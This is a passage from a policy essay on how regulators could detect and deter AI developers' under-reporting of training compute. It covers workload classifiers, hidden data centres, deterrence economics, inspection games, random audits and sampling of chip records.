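Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 workloads that developers have declared as something other than training, and 10 of them are hidden training. A classifier with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06% would flag nearly all of the 10, but also about 30 of the 990 honest workloads. Only about one flag in four would be correct, so a flag justifies a closer look but does not establish guilt.

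In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the flags were correct. The same classifier's flags are less often correct in the example because training makes up only 1% of the workloads, compared with more than 60% of the runs in their data. If only one workload in 1,000 were hidden training, there would be about 31 false flags for each true one.

The example also simplifies their results by applying error rates for 30-second windows to whole workloads. A chip produces 86,400 windows in thirty days, so at a 3.06% error rate, an honest operator would have about 2,600 flagged per chip. A regulator would therefore want to see a sustained pattern before acting, which would filter out isolated errors but not an honest operator's workload that resembles training throughout. The error rate for whole workloads could be much lower or much higher than 3%.

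A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 10 true flags and one false one. A power probe is not ideal for this, because an honest workload that produces training-like readings on the chip's own sensors may do the same on the probe. Job logs, purchase records and staff interviews are more likely to show whether a flag is correct.

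They may also be needed to establish how much training took place. Fine-tuning a small model is training, but it is legal under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. To show a violation, the regulator has to add up the flagged chip-hours and work out how many operations the chips performed, so the arguments about utilisation and counting rules apply here too.

### Undeclared hardware

None of these tools works on a chip that the regulator doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed the ways of finding hidden data centres and asked how small a site could be before each method fails. They conclude that if nobody is trying to hide them, sites are mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips.

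A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets, so satellite images are much less useful for finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

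Finding a data centre is also easier than knowing what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite images as unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Power records have a similar limitation, because some factories and cryptocurrency mines use power in much the same way as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so the regulator would again have a list of suspected sites, most of them innocent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining images with inspections, suppliers' documents and public sources such as news reports.

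Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) also finds that very large hidden sites are feasible only under demanding conditions, and that their construction is easier to spot than the finished site.

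Sites in this range are big enough to break the proposed limits. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in just under ten months. A site with 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ in about a month. A site with 1,000, well below the size satellites reliably detect, could still reach 10²⁵ in ten months. A limit of 10²⁵ would therefore be considerably harder to enforce against hidden sites than a limit of 10²⁶.

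Researchers disagree about whether developers could also spread a very large run across many small sites. Seferis and Fist doubted that this would work at the largest scales. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that it is feasible, though less efficient, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting in response.

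Tracking chips may work better than looking for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is still ten times as many as the largest hidden site they consider would hold, and knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. But only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a regulator could track new ones from the factory and would then only have to search for those already in circulation.

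Koopmanschap and Barten wrote about international agreements, in which the party hiding the site may be a government that can keep inspectors out. A company hiding a site from its own government has to buy electricity, obtain building permits and file tax returns. Their estimates may therefore be too pessimistic for a domestic regulator with access to those records.

### From test results to d and e

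The detection rate, d, depends on more than the classifier's 98.9% recall. An audit leads to a sanction only if the instruments cover the right chips, the classifier flags the work, investigators confirm that it was an undeclared run, and the sanction survives appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of hidden runs take place on monitored chips, that investigators confirm 70% of the true flags, and that 80% of the resulting sanctions stand. Then d is 0.8 × 0.989 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.44. Improving the classifier would barely raise d, but better investigators or wider coverage would raise it a lot.

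Developers also choose where to hide training. If the regulator watches declared chips closely but rarely finds undeclared ones, a developer that intends to cheat will prefer undeclared chips, so the relevant d is the one for those chips. But buying and housing thousands of chips in secret is expensive, which reduces the gain from hiding, G. Monitoring declared chips can therefore deter some developers even if it would never catch those who use undeclared ones.

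The false finding rate, e, also differs from the classifiers' 3.06% false flag rate. A developer with 100 honest workloads, each with an independent 3.06% chance of a false flag, has a 96% chance of getting at least one. If flags led straight to fines, nearly every large developer would eventually pay one, even if it was honest. If investigators examine each flag properly, e could be far below 3%, but the experiments tested only classifiers, so they can't show how far.

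For declared hardware with trustworthy readings, the results make a high d plausible. For a small undeclared site, d may be close to zero unless someone who knows about it talks. These judgements are based on desk analysis and tests on a handful of chips. The researchers also devised the disguises themselves, without a company's budget or commercial incentive to succeed. Anyone using d to set penalties or audit rates should try a wide range of values.

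## When is truthful reporting the best response?

A developer thinking of hiding a training run can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. If the expected loss equals or exceeds the gain, the developer does at least as well by telling the truth. A regulator can use economists' formula for this comparison to work out how often it must audit for a given penalty to deter hiding. The formula is theoretical, and no regulator has tried it on AI developers. The figures in the worked example below are hypothetical.

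### The deterrence condition

The regulator audits an honest developer with probability a. The audit wrongly leads to a sanction with probability e, and the sanction costs the developer F. On average, then, honesty costs the developer

a × e × F

A developer that hides a run gains G. It faces the same chance of an audit, but the audit now leads to a sanction with probability d. Its expected result is

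G − a × d × F

Honesty is the better choice when the honest developer's expected loss leaves it no worse off than hiding would, which means −a × e × F ≥ G − a × d × F. Moving both penalty terms to the same side gives the deterrence condition:

a × (d − e) × F ≥ G

The left side is the extra penalty a developer should expect if it hides a run. If audits punish honest and dishonest developers equally often, d − e is zero, and no penalty, however large, will deter anyone.

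The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, applied this reasoning to what people report to a tax office.

In *An Evasive Topic*, a later survey, Sandmo explains that their model treats a tax return much like an investment decision. Declared income is like a safe asset, because the taxpayer knows what tax is due on it. Undeclared income is risky, because the taxpayer pays nothing on it if the tax office misses it and a penalty rate if the office finds it. Hiding some income is worthwhile if the tax rate is higher than the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty rate. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, for example, hiding is worthwhile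 unless the chance of discovery is at least one half. This is the deterrence condition for an auditor that never makes a mistake, with d = 1 and e = 0.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) adds mistakes to the model and derives the same inequality for cases that always reach a court. It credits a 1986 paper by Png with showing that the two kinds of error weaken deterrence equally. Deterrence depends only on the difference between d and e, so a one-percentage-point rise in e weakens it as much as a one-point fall in d.

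Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questioned whether wrongful findings always weaken deterrence. According to Rizzolli and Stanca's description of his later work, the exception is mistaken identity, where a crime has plainly happened and the court blames the wrong person. Someone who commits a crime can also be blamed for another person's, so this risk gives nobody a reason to offend. Disputes about under-reporting are usually about whether there was a violation at all, so Png's result should mostly hold. It might not hold if inspectors found an undeclared data centre and attributed it to the wrong company.

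### A worked example

Suppose a developer could gain $60 million by hiding a training run from its report. An audit has a 0.8 chance of detecting a hidden run and a 0.03 chance of wrongly finding a violation in a truthful report, so hiding the run raises the chance that an audit leads to a penalty by 0.77. For truthful reporting to be the best response, the probability of an audit times the penalty must be at least $60 million ÷ 0.77, or about $78 million. A penalty of $78 million is therefore enough if the regulator audits every report, but it has to be $156 million if the regulator audits only half of them.

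A detection rate (d) of 0.8 is generous, since the earlier illustration based on the detection tools came to only 0.44. At 0.44, a × F has to reach about $146 million. It has to reach $857 million if d is 0.1, and $3 billion if d is 0.05. Hidden sites are such a problem for enforcement because, as d gets close to e, the penalty needed to deter hiding soon exceeds anything a court is likely to impose.

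The gain is also uncertain. Sixty million dollars might be reasonable for a reporting threshold, but the gain from evading a limit could be far larger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to make developers get approval before very large training runs, noted that the most capable models already cost over $100 million to train and projected that one would cost $1 billion by 2027. If a developer expected a $500 million profit from a forbidden model, a × F would have to reach about $650 million, more than eight times its value in the example.

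### Do the fines in current laws pass?

At the example's error rates, the largest gain a fine can deter is the fine multiplied by a × 0.77. The table lists this amount for the maximum fines in the three AI laws with a clear compute threshold.

| Maximum fine | Largest gain deterred, auditing every report | Largest gain deterred, auditing one report in ten |
|---|---|---|
| New York: $1,000 a day for a year | $0.28 million | $0.03 million |
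| California: $1 million | $0.77 million | $0.08 million |
| New York: $3 million for a later violation | $2.3 million | $0.23 million |
| EU: €15 million | €11.6 million | €1.2 million |
| EU: 3% of a $40 billion turnover | $924 million | $92 million |

The American fines are far too small to deter a $60 million gain, even if officials checked every developer every year. California's fine applies per violation, but the Attorney General would have to prove about 78 violations to reach $78 million. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter the biggest companies. For a developer with a $40 billion turnover, it is $1.2 billion, so an audit probability of about 0.065 would be enough.

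The EU's maximum fine deters smaller developers much less, because it depends on turnover while the gain from hiding may not. A company needs turnover of about $2.6 billion before 3% of it reaches $78 million. For companies with less turnover, the fine alone could not deter a $60 million gain even if the European Commission audited every report. A new company with little revenue but plenty of investors' money could afford a very large training run while facing a fairly small fine.

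These comparisons may understate how well the laws deter lying, since F includes more than the fine. A company that sells to governments might lose far more from a finding that it lied than from a $1 million fine. But the fines in the table are maximums. If the Commission imposed a tenth of its maximum on the largest developer, it would need to audit about 65% of reports instead of 6.5%.

### Fewer audits or smaller penalties?

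Many combinations of a and F satisfy the condition, and some cost the regulator much less than others. Each combination in the next table is just enough to deter a $60 million gain. The final column shows how widely a year's wrongful penalties vary around their average, measured by the standard deviation.

| Penalty | Audit probability | Cost of audits per year | Chance of a wrongful penalty for an honest developer per year | Expected wrongful penalty per year | Standard deviation |
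|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $78 million | 1 | $20 million | 3% | $2.3 million | $13 million |
| $300 million | 0.26 | $5.2 million | 0.8% | $2.3 million | $26 million |
| $1.2 billion | 0.065 | $1.3 million | 0.2% | $2.3 million | $53 million |

Raising the penalty from $78 million to $1.2 billion saves the regulator almost $19 million a year. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average penalty, the state can make this kind of saving on police and courts by convicting fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly, without weakening deterrence. Fines suit this approach because somebody else receives the money, whereas imprisonment burdens society as well as the prisoner. He suggested that the same saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught few of them.

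In the extreme case, a penalty of $78 billion and one audit of the whole industry every hundred years would satisfy the formula, but it is hard to believe that any developer would take this seriously.

Honest developers gain nothing on average from the saving. In every row, each one's expected wrongful penalty is 3% of $78 million, or about $2.3 million. For ten developers that is about $23 million a year, more than it would cost to audit all of them. If the regulator made fewer mistakes, so that e fell from 3% to 1%, each developer's expected wrongful penalty would drop to about $0.8 million, and the penalty needed for deterrence would also fall slightly.

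As audits become rarer, an honest developer is less likely to lose money but could lose much more. With audits every year, it has a 3% chance of losing $78 million. With an audit probability of 0.065, it has about a 0.2% chance of losing $1.2 billion. A developer that cares only about its average loss would consider these equally bad, but a risk-averse one, which would pay something to avoid a gamble, would much prefer annual audits.

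Rizzolli and Stanca show that risk aversion also makes wrongful penalties worse for deterrence than missed violations. An honest developer pays the penalty out of its ordinary wealth, while a dishonest one also has the gain from hiding, so the same sum hurts the honest developer more. They tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from each other under various rates of error. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, but wrongful penalties weakened it more. The difference disappeared once they held constant the expected benefit of stealing, adjusted for attitudes to risk. This suggests that ordinary risk aversion explains the result, without any special resentment of injustice. The experiments are good evidence that e matters, though companies may weigh risks differently from people in a laboratory.

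The choice between audits and penalties also depends on developers' attitudes to risk. Becker found that a higher penalty deters a risk-averse offender more than an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and that the reverse is true of someone who likes risk. People with experience of the courts often say that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, which in his model implies that criminals tend to like risk. It isn't obvious which group AI developers belong to. An established company with a profitable business has a lot to lose, while a start-up that expects to fail unless it catches up with its rivals may be willing to gamble. Frequent audits would probably work better on the start-up than a large penalty.

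### Limits on large penalties

A penalty can't deter a company that is unable to pay it. *The judgment proof problem* concerns this difficulty in accident law.

In an example from *The judgment proof problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 faces a liability of $100,000, so they would never pay $70,000 of it. Full insurance would be unattractive because seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they could otherwise leave to others.

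A fine of $1.2 billion costs a developer with $50 million in assets no more than a fine of $50 million, because its investors generally don't have to pay the difference. Even if the regulator audited every report, fines could deter this developer from misreporting only if it stood to gain no more than $38.5 million. A larger company could also try to limit its fine by training the model in a subsidiary that owns very little. The regulator could make the parent company liable or require a deposit before training, though a deposit large enough to deter hiding would also keep out some honest developers. The threat of losing permission to sell the model may work better, because even a company with no cash has future sales to lose.

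Courts also limit penalties. Sandmo points out that the basic tax model treats discovery as conviction, although a court may reject the tax office's assessment. In the compute example, d already includes the chance that a sanction survives appeal. But judges may want stronger evidence before they confirm a very large fine, and the company has more reason to fight it, so d may fall as F rises. Suppose the regulator raises the penalty from $300 million to $1.2 billion. If e stays at 0.03 and d falls from 0.8 to below about 0.22, the larger penalty deters less than the smaller one. A higher standard of proof would probably lower e too, offsetting some of the lost deterrence.

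Managers decide what to report, but the company pays the fine. A manager who expects a bonus for releasing a model on time may hide a run even if this is bad for the shareholders, particularly if the manager expects to leave before an audit. Making managers personally liable addresses this problem. If hiding a run would earn a manager a $2 million bonus and the audit probability is 0.26, a personal loss worth $10 million, including damage to the manager's career, would be enough to offset the bonus. That is far less than the $300 million needed to deter the company. However, wrongful findings would then fall on individuals, who are likely to be more risk-averse than companies and may refuse to sign reports or insist on very cautious ones.

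Damage to reputation doesn't depend on a court, and it can exceed the fine. Sandmo describes how economists add it to the tax model as a stigma that makes being caught worse than the financial loss alone. But it is an unreliable tool for a regulator, because a false accusation can damage an honest developer's reputation before anyone corrects it.

Very large penalties may also persuade honest developers to leave. Sandmo quotes Adam Smith's warning that penalties for tax evasion often ruin people and so deprive the community of the benefit of their capital. Rizzolli and Stanca cite research showing that judicial errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities, and that risk aversion makes the effect stronger. An average cost of $2.3 million a year is unlikely to drive out a company with billions in revenue, but a small chance of losing $1.2 billion through somebody else's mistake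 might. Leaving is easier if the law covers only training within the country, because the developer can train elsewhere and keep its customers. If the law covers every model sold there, leaving means giving up those sales.

### Why most people pay their taxes anyway

Economists have used the formula most often to study tax evasion, where it predicts more cheating than many of them consider realistic. *Why do people pay taxes* (2007) puts realistic audit probabilities at 1% to 3%, and the penalty at 0.5 to 2 times the evaded tax, on top of the tax itself. Even with the highest of these figures, a taxpayer who evades £1 of tax would keep 91p on average. The standard model therefore predicts that nearly everyone will cheat.

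Sandmo offers several explanations for why taxpayers report truthfully. They may think an audit is much more likely than it is. Many have no real opportunity to cheat, because their employer reports their wages directly to the tax office, which makes detection almost certain. Others would feel guilty about cheating. He calls this guilt a "conscience tax", which has the same effect as a higher penalty when someone is deciding whether to start cheating.

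Some of these explanations might apply to AI developers. Their staff have consciences, and a developer may not know how often the regulator audits. But a few large companies with good lawyers would probably estimate their chances of being caught better than millions of taxpayers do. Employers' reports would have an equivalent only if a third party reported on developers. Cloud companies and chip sellers could report their large customers, which would raise d for rented or traceable hardware without higher fines. A developer that trains on its own chips would be more like a self-employed taxpayer, whose reports the tax office has fewer ways to check.

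### Would a large developer lie?

The Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to a government about it, because there is a good chance the lie will eventually come out.

Truthful reporting is plausibly the best response when the alternative is to leave a run out entirely, especially if reporting it would only lead to some tests and paperwork. Transformer was defending that kind of rule, in which a threshold decides which models to test. Under a hard limit, the company would have much more to gain from hiding a run. *Certified Safe* proposes a stricter system, and the first of the five major challenges it lists is developers using models without approval, for instance internally.

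The argument also assumes that the company is likely to get caught. In the example with a $1.2 billion penalty, a developer that hides one run has only about a 5% chance of being sanctioned. The deterrence comes almost entirely from the size of the penalty, so Transformer's reasoning would not apply unless whistleblowers or other sources made discovery much more likely.

More importantly, a developer can under-report without lying outright. A company that would never conceal a training run might still choose a counting method that keeps the run under the threshold, and its lawyers could defend that choice. Transformer does not discuss this possibility.

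Sandmo notes that someone who legally avoids tax through a loophole has to report the transaction to claim the benefit, while an evader has to hide it. A developer that discloses its work and argues for a favourable count is closer to an avoider. But in California, a developer whose preferred method puts it below 10²⁶ operations can publish nothing, so outsiders never see how it counted.

The deterrence condition helps little when a developer and the regulator honestly disagree about which operations count. If the law excuses reasonable judgements made in good faith, the penalty F is close to zero, and more audits won't change the developer's choice. The regulator first has to say which operations count and require developers to show how they added them up. A developer that still leaves out any of these operations would then be making a false report, and the penalty would apply.

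## How well do random audits work?

Random audits can deter developers from hiding training runs, and they cost much less than checking every report. They work well only on chips the regulator knows about, and only if it keeps auditing after years of finding no violations. No regulator has yet tried them on training compute, so the evidence comes from economic theory, laboratory experiments, and field studies of taxpayers and air pollution.

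### Why choose at random?

If developers can predict which reports the regulator will check, they can cheat on the others. Suppose the regulator audits only reports between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because figures just below the EU threshold look suspicious. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ could declare 7 × 10²⁴ and avoid an audit. Under random selection, every report has some chance of being audited, whatever figure the developer declares.

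Audits work less well when their timing is predictable. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the other days. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the temporary improvement. An AI developer can pause a training run and resume it a day later, so it could plan around announced inspection dates at least as easily as a factory can.

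Random audits also let the regulator estimate how common cheating is. If it audits 200 randomly chosen reports and finds 10 false ones, its best estimate is that 5% of all reports are false, and the true figure is probably between 2% and 9%. If audits catch only 80% of false reports, the best estimate rises to about 6%. The regulator can't make this estimate from audits prompted by suspicion, because suspicious reports are not typical of all reports.

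Auditing a random sample of developers is less useful when there are only ten of them. A regulator that audits five and finds nothing wrong has learned little about the other five. But each developer has a very large number of computing records, and an auditor can sample those instead.

### Checking only some reports

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which one side knows something that the other can learn only through a costly check, a problem economists call "costly state verification." In one version, a firm borrows from an investor who cannot see how much the firm has earned. If checks cannot be random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays the investor a fixed amount in good years, and bears the cost of an inspection only when it claims that it can't pay. Reports of high earnings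 need no checking, since the firm gains nothing by exaggerating. For a compute rule, the claims worth checking come from developers that say they are below the threshold, including those that imply it by not reporting.

Random checks can deter lying at a lower cost than checking every claim. Suppose the firm earns either $100 million or $40 million, and owes the investor $50 million after a good year and $20 million after a bad one. After a good year, an honest firm keeps $50 million. A firm that pretends the year was bad keeps $80 million unless the investor checks, in which case it loses everything. If the investor randomly checks three in eight claims of a bad year, a lying firm keeps 5/8 × $80 million = $50 million on average, so it gains nothing by lying. This saves five-eighths of the cost of checking every such claim, and even fewer checks would deter a risk-averse firm.

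Townsend proved that random audits can achieve such a saving in a case with two levels of income, and acknowledged that this was a major criticism of the non-random contracts in the rest of his paper. He also noted that checks could, in theory, be made arbitrarily rare if there were no limit to how much a liar could suffer. Real penalties are limited, for the same reasons that a $78 billion fine is hard to believe.

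Ten years later, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that some random auditing is best in very general circumstances, and that the auditor should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Like a penalty, a reward makes honesty more attractive relative to lying, which helps when a developer could not pay a larger fine. For example, a regulator might offer faster approval of the next training run.

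These results assume that the auditor does what it promised. In Townsend's model, the two sides agree on the odds of a check in advance, and a random draw they both trust, such as from an urn, determines whether it takes place. A regulator usually has more freedom to choose whether to audit.

### What if the regulator can't commit?

A regulator that decides each year whether audits are worth the money is playing what economists call an inspection game. The regulator wants to audit only the developers that are cheating, while a developer wants to cheat only when it won't be audited. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares this game to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball is going and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side, so a player who becomes predictable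 will lose.

In the running example, a developer gains $60 million by hiding a run, an audit catches a hidden run with probability 0.8, and the penalty is $300 million. Suppose also that an audit costs the regulator $2 million, that the regulator values each violation it catches at $50 million, and that it never punishes an honest developer (e = 0). Then the two sides settle at these rates:

chance that a developer hides a run = audit cost ÷ (d × value of a caught violation) = 2 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 5%

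audit probability = G ÷ (d × F) = 60 ÷ (0.8 × 300) = 25%

If developers hid runs less than 5% of the time, the average audit would be worth less to the regulator than the $2 million it cost, so the regulator would stop auditing and developers would hide more runs. If they hid runs more often than that, the average audit would be worth more than it cost, so the regulator would audit everyone and developers would no longer gain from hiding runs. The only rates at which neither side would gain by changing its behavior are 5% for hiding and 25% for auditing. With ten developers, that means about one hidden run every two years, and the regulator catches one in five of them.

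The formulas have a strange consequence. The penalty appears only in the second one, so raising it reduces audits but not violations.

| Change to the example | Chance of hiding | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| Penalty rises to $1.2 billion | 5% | 6.25% |
| An audit costs $1 million instead of $2 million | 2.5% | 25% |
| The regulator values a caught violation at $100 million | 2.5% | 25% |
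| The detection rate falls to 0.44 | 9.1% | 45% |

A larger penalty deters developers at first. The regulator then finds fewer violations and cuts back on audits until hiding compute is as attractive as before. Hiding falls only if audits become cheaper, more accurate or more valuable to the regulator. Better detection tools therefore both deter developers directly and give the regulator a reason to keep auditing.

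If the detection rate is very low, there is no such balance. At d = 0.05, which might be realistic for a hidden site, a cheating developer would lose only $15 million on average even if it were audited every time, so it would always hide the run.

### What commitment changes

Suppose the regulator can bind itself to audit each developer with probability 26%. A developer that hides a run then expects to lose 0.26 × 0.8 × $300 million, or $62.4 million, which is more than the $60 million it gains, so a developer that cares only about money hides nothing. Auditing ten developers at this rate costs $5.2 million a year, compared with $5 million in the inspection game, and hiding falls from 5% to zero.

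Penalties also regain their usual effect when the regulator is committed. A committed regulator that raises the penalty to $1.2 billion can cut its audits to just over 6% without increasing hiding. The earlier comparison between rare audits with large penalties and frequent audits with small ones assumed a committed regulator.

A committed regulator spends $5.2 million a year and catches nobody, because the audits deter violations. A finance ministry that sees no violations may conclude that the audits are a waste of money. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes this problem. Once the other side has reported, a costly audit is no longer in the auditor's interest. The paper adds that a random policy is extremely hard for outsiders to monitor. If the regulator promises a 26% chance of an audit and audits one developer out of ten this year, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke its promise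 or drew few names by chance.

A regulator could use a public draw to show that it audits as often as it says it does. It would publish the odds, let an independent body draw the names, and announce afterwards that it had completed the audits. A legislature could keep the regulator from auditing too rarely by writing a minimum audit rate into law, as Illinois has done in a cruder way by requiring an audit every year. But a legal minimum doesn't guarantee that the audits will be thorough.

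Another approach is to give audit decisions to someone with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, showed that a government could do as well as under full commitment by handing its tax-audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on a few publicly observable totals. If the government kept control and committed itself directly to the same totals, it would do worse. This supports giving compute audits to an office with its own head and budget, separate from the officials who would like to spend the money on something else. Choosing what to reward is the hard part, because an office paid for each violation it finds would have a motive to report violations that did not happen.

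A regulator with too few inspectors could also adjust the allowances it grants. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) consider a case where everyone wants as large an allowance as possible and the authority can check only some of them. In their solution, the authority combines targeted random audits with some distortion of the allowances. A regulator that gave each developer a compute allowance would face a similar problem.

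### Do people play the inspection game this way?

In the laboratory, higher punishment deters people more than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker ran two experiments at the University of Leipzig with 196 participants, who earned money in a quiz and then spent 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other. Each had an inspector, who could pay to find out whether that person had stolen and earned a reward for catching a theft. A thief gained 5 points. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the second experiment reversed the order.

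The theory predicted that the higher punishment would reduce inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. The effect on thefts seemed stronger than the effect on inspections. At the high punishment, inspectors checked more often than predicted and thieves stole less.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not perfectly rational. Inspectors cut back on inspections less than perfectly rational inspectors would, so crime stays risky. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) adds that people learn slowly in these situations.

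It is unclear how well this carries over to AI developers. A company with a legal department may behave more as the theory predicts than a participant in a laboratory experiment does, particularly if it can find out how many audits the regulator does. But the participants had 30 rounds to learn. A developer that trains one or two very large models a year would need decades to get as much practice, and the regulator's staff and budget would change in the meantime. A higher penalty would therefore probably reduce hiding for some time, even without commitment, but it would be unwise to rely on this if audits were visibly disappearing.

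The result also depends on who keeps the fine. In the example above, the regulator values a caught violation at $50 million regardless of the fine. If it also kept the $300 million fine, each caught violation would be worth $350 million to it, and the chance of hiding would fall to 0.7%. Larger fines would then deter hiding even in theory. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports an experiment on an inspection game in which theory predicts that fines reduce violations, and they did.

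The same theory predicts that rewarding developers for compliance will backfire. If the regulator had to pay $1 million to every developer that passed an audit, it would have less reason to audit, and the chance of hiding in the example would rise from 5% to 7.3%. Rewards suit a regulator that has committed to a fixed audit rate, because it can't respond by auditing less.

Here too, experiments support the idea more than theory does. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) had employers inspect workers who might be shirking. Rewards and punishments reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when employers could also use them without inspecting. However, an employer can often tell from a worker's output that something is wrong, while a regulator has no such evidence about a training run it doesn't know exists.

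### Sampling computing records

A developer's records could state what each chip was doing on each day. For a company with 100,000 chips, this would produce 36.5 million entries a year, far too many to check. Fortunately, an auditor who wants to know whether there are any false entries needs only a small random sample:

chance of missing every false entry = (1 − share of entries that are false)^(number of draws)

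If 1% of the entries in an archive are false, an auditor who draws 299 at random has just over a 95% chance of drawing at least one false entry. The auditor needs about the same number of draws for 100 million entries as for 100,000. The share of false entries matters much more, since the same chance takes 29 draws if 10% are false and almost 3,000 if 0.1% are.

Large runs are therefore the easiest to find. If the company's chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 8% of a year's entries, and 36 draws would be enough. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 0.8% and need about 370 draws.

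The arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry drawn. An auditor who recognised only half of them would need 598 draws instead of 299. Audits can also turn up honest mistakes. If a software fault makes one entry in 1,000 wrong, 299 draws have a 26% chance of including at least one such entry, so a single bad entry can't prove that a developer cheated.

An auditor also needs something to compare the entries with, because a developer that hides a run will write plausible records for the chips it used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early solution. Software built into each chip would occasionally copy the part of the model's weights, or parameters, held in the chip's memory. It would do this at random moments, since a developer that knew the schedule could load a fake model just beforehand. The developer would keep each copy, and the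 chip would record the copy's hash.

The developer would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes. The developer would then have to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. Inventing a training run that leads to exactly the right weights should be extremely difficult, though Shavit leaves open the problem of how to check transcripts.

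Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to sample. A developer needs at least 314 H100s to do a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. If it owns 100,000, only about 0.3% of its chips can hold evidence of the run. Each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips involved will make at least one in any given month. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to sample 771 chips a year. This is about twice the 370 draws above, mainly because Shavit assumes that the developer gets full speed out of every chip, so fewer chips take part. Inspectors would need to sample only 60 chips a year for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

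Copies made before a run crosses the limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's calculation therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. A regulator that wanted the same assurance at the limit itself would have to plan for runs half as large, and so sample about twice as many chips.

Shavit also estimated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to find a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Epoch AI now counts about 20 million leading AI chips, twice as many as in Shavit's estimate, so checking them would take roughly twice as many inspectors.

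### Records fixed in advance

Many existing chips lack the security features that Shavit's plan requires. It would also have to exempt some chips, because the built-in software can't easily distinguish AI training from climate modelling and other scientific work.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps the random sampling but replaces the chips' own records with hashes of network traffic. The inspector receives the hashes as the traffic passes, so the developer is committed to one record of it before learning which parts the inspector will check. If the developer can't later produce data that match a chosen hash, it fails the check. If the data match but rerunning the declared work gives a different result, an investigation is required, because a technical fault could have caused the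 difference.

An inspector can sample these records long after the developer made them and analyse them with software that did not exist at the time. A developer that wants to cheat therefore has to anticipate future methods of analysis as well as current ones. However, the draft acknowledges that the developer could practise in private on a copy of the system until it found a trick that worked.

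The draft is about agreements between rival states, and Naci Cankaya wrote it partly to attract criticism. He considers a model's total training compute too coarse a figure to verify on its own, since it gives little information about how the model was trained or used. This objection is weaker for a compute limit, because the limit applies to the total itself. An inspector could still use the records to check whether the individual jobs add up to the declared figure.

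Cankaya also wants both sides to test the system for false alarms beforehand and agree on steps for investigating them. Sampling won't deter cheats who can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the agreement won't last if the inspector treats every fault as cheating.

### Chips outside the sample

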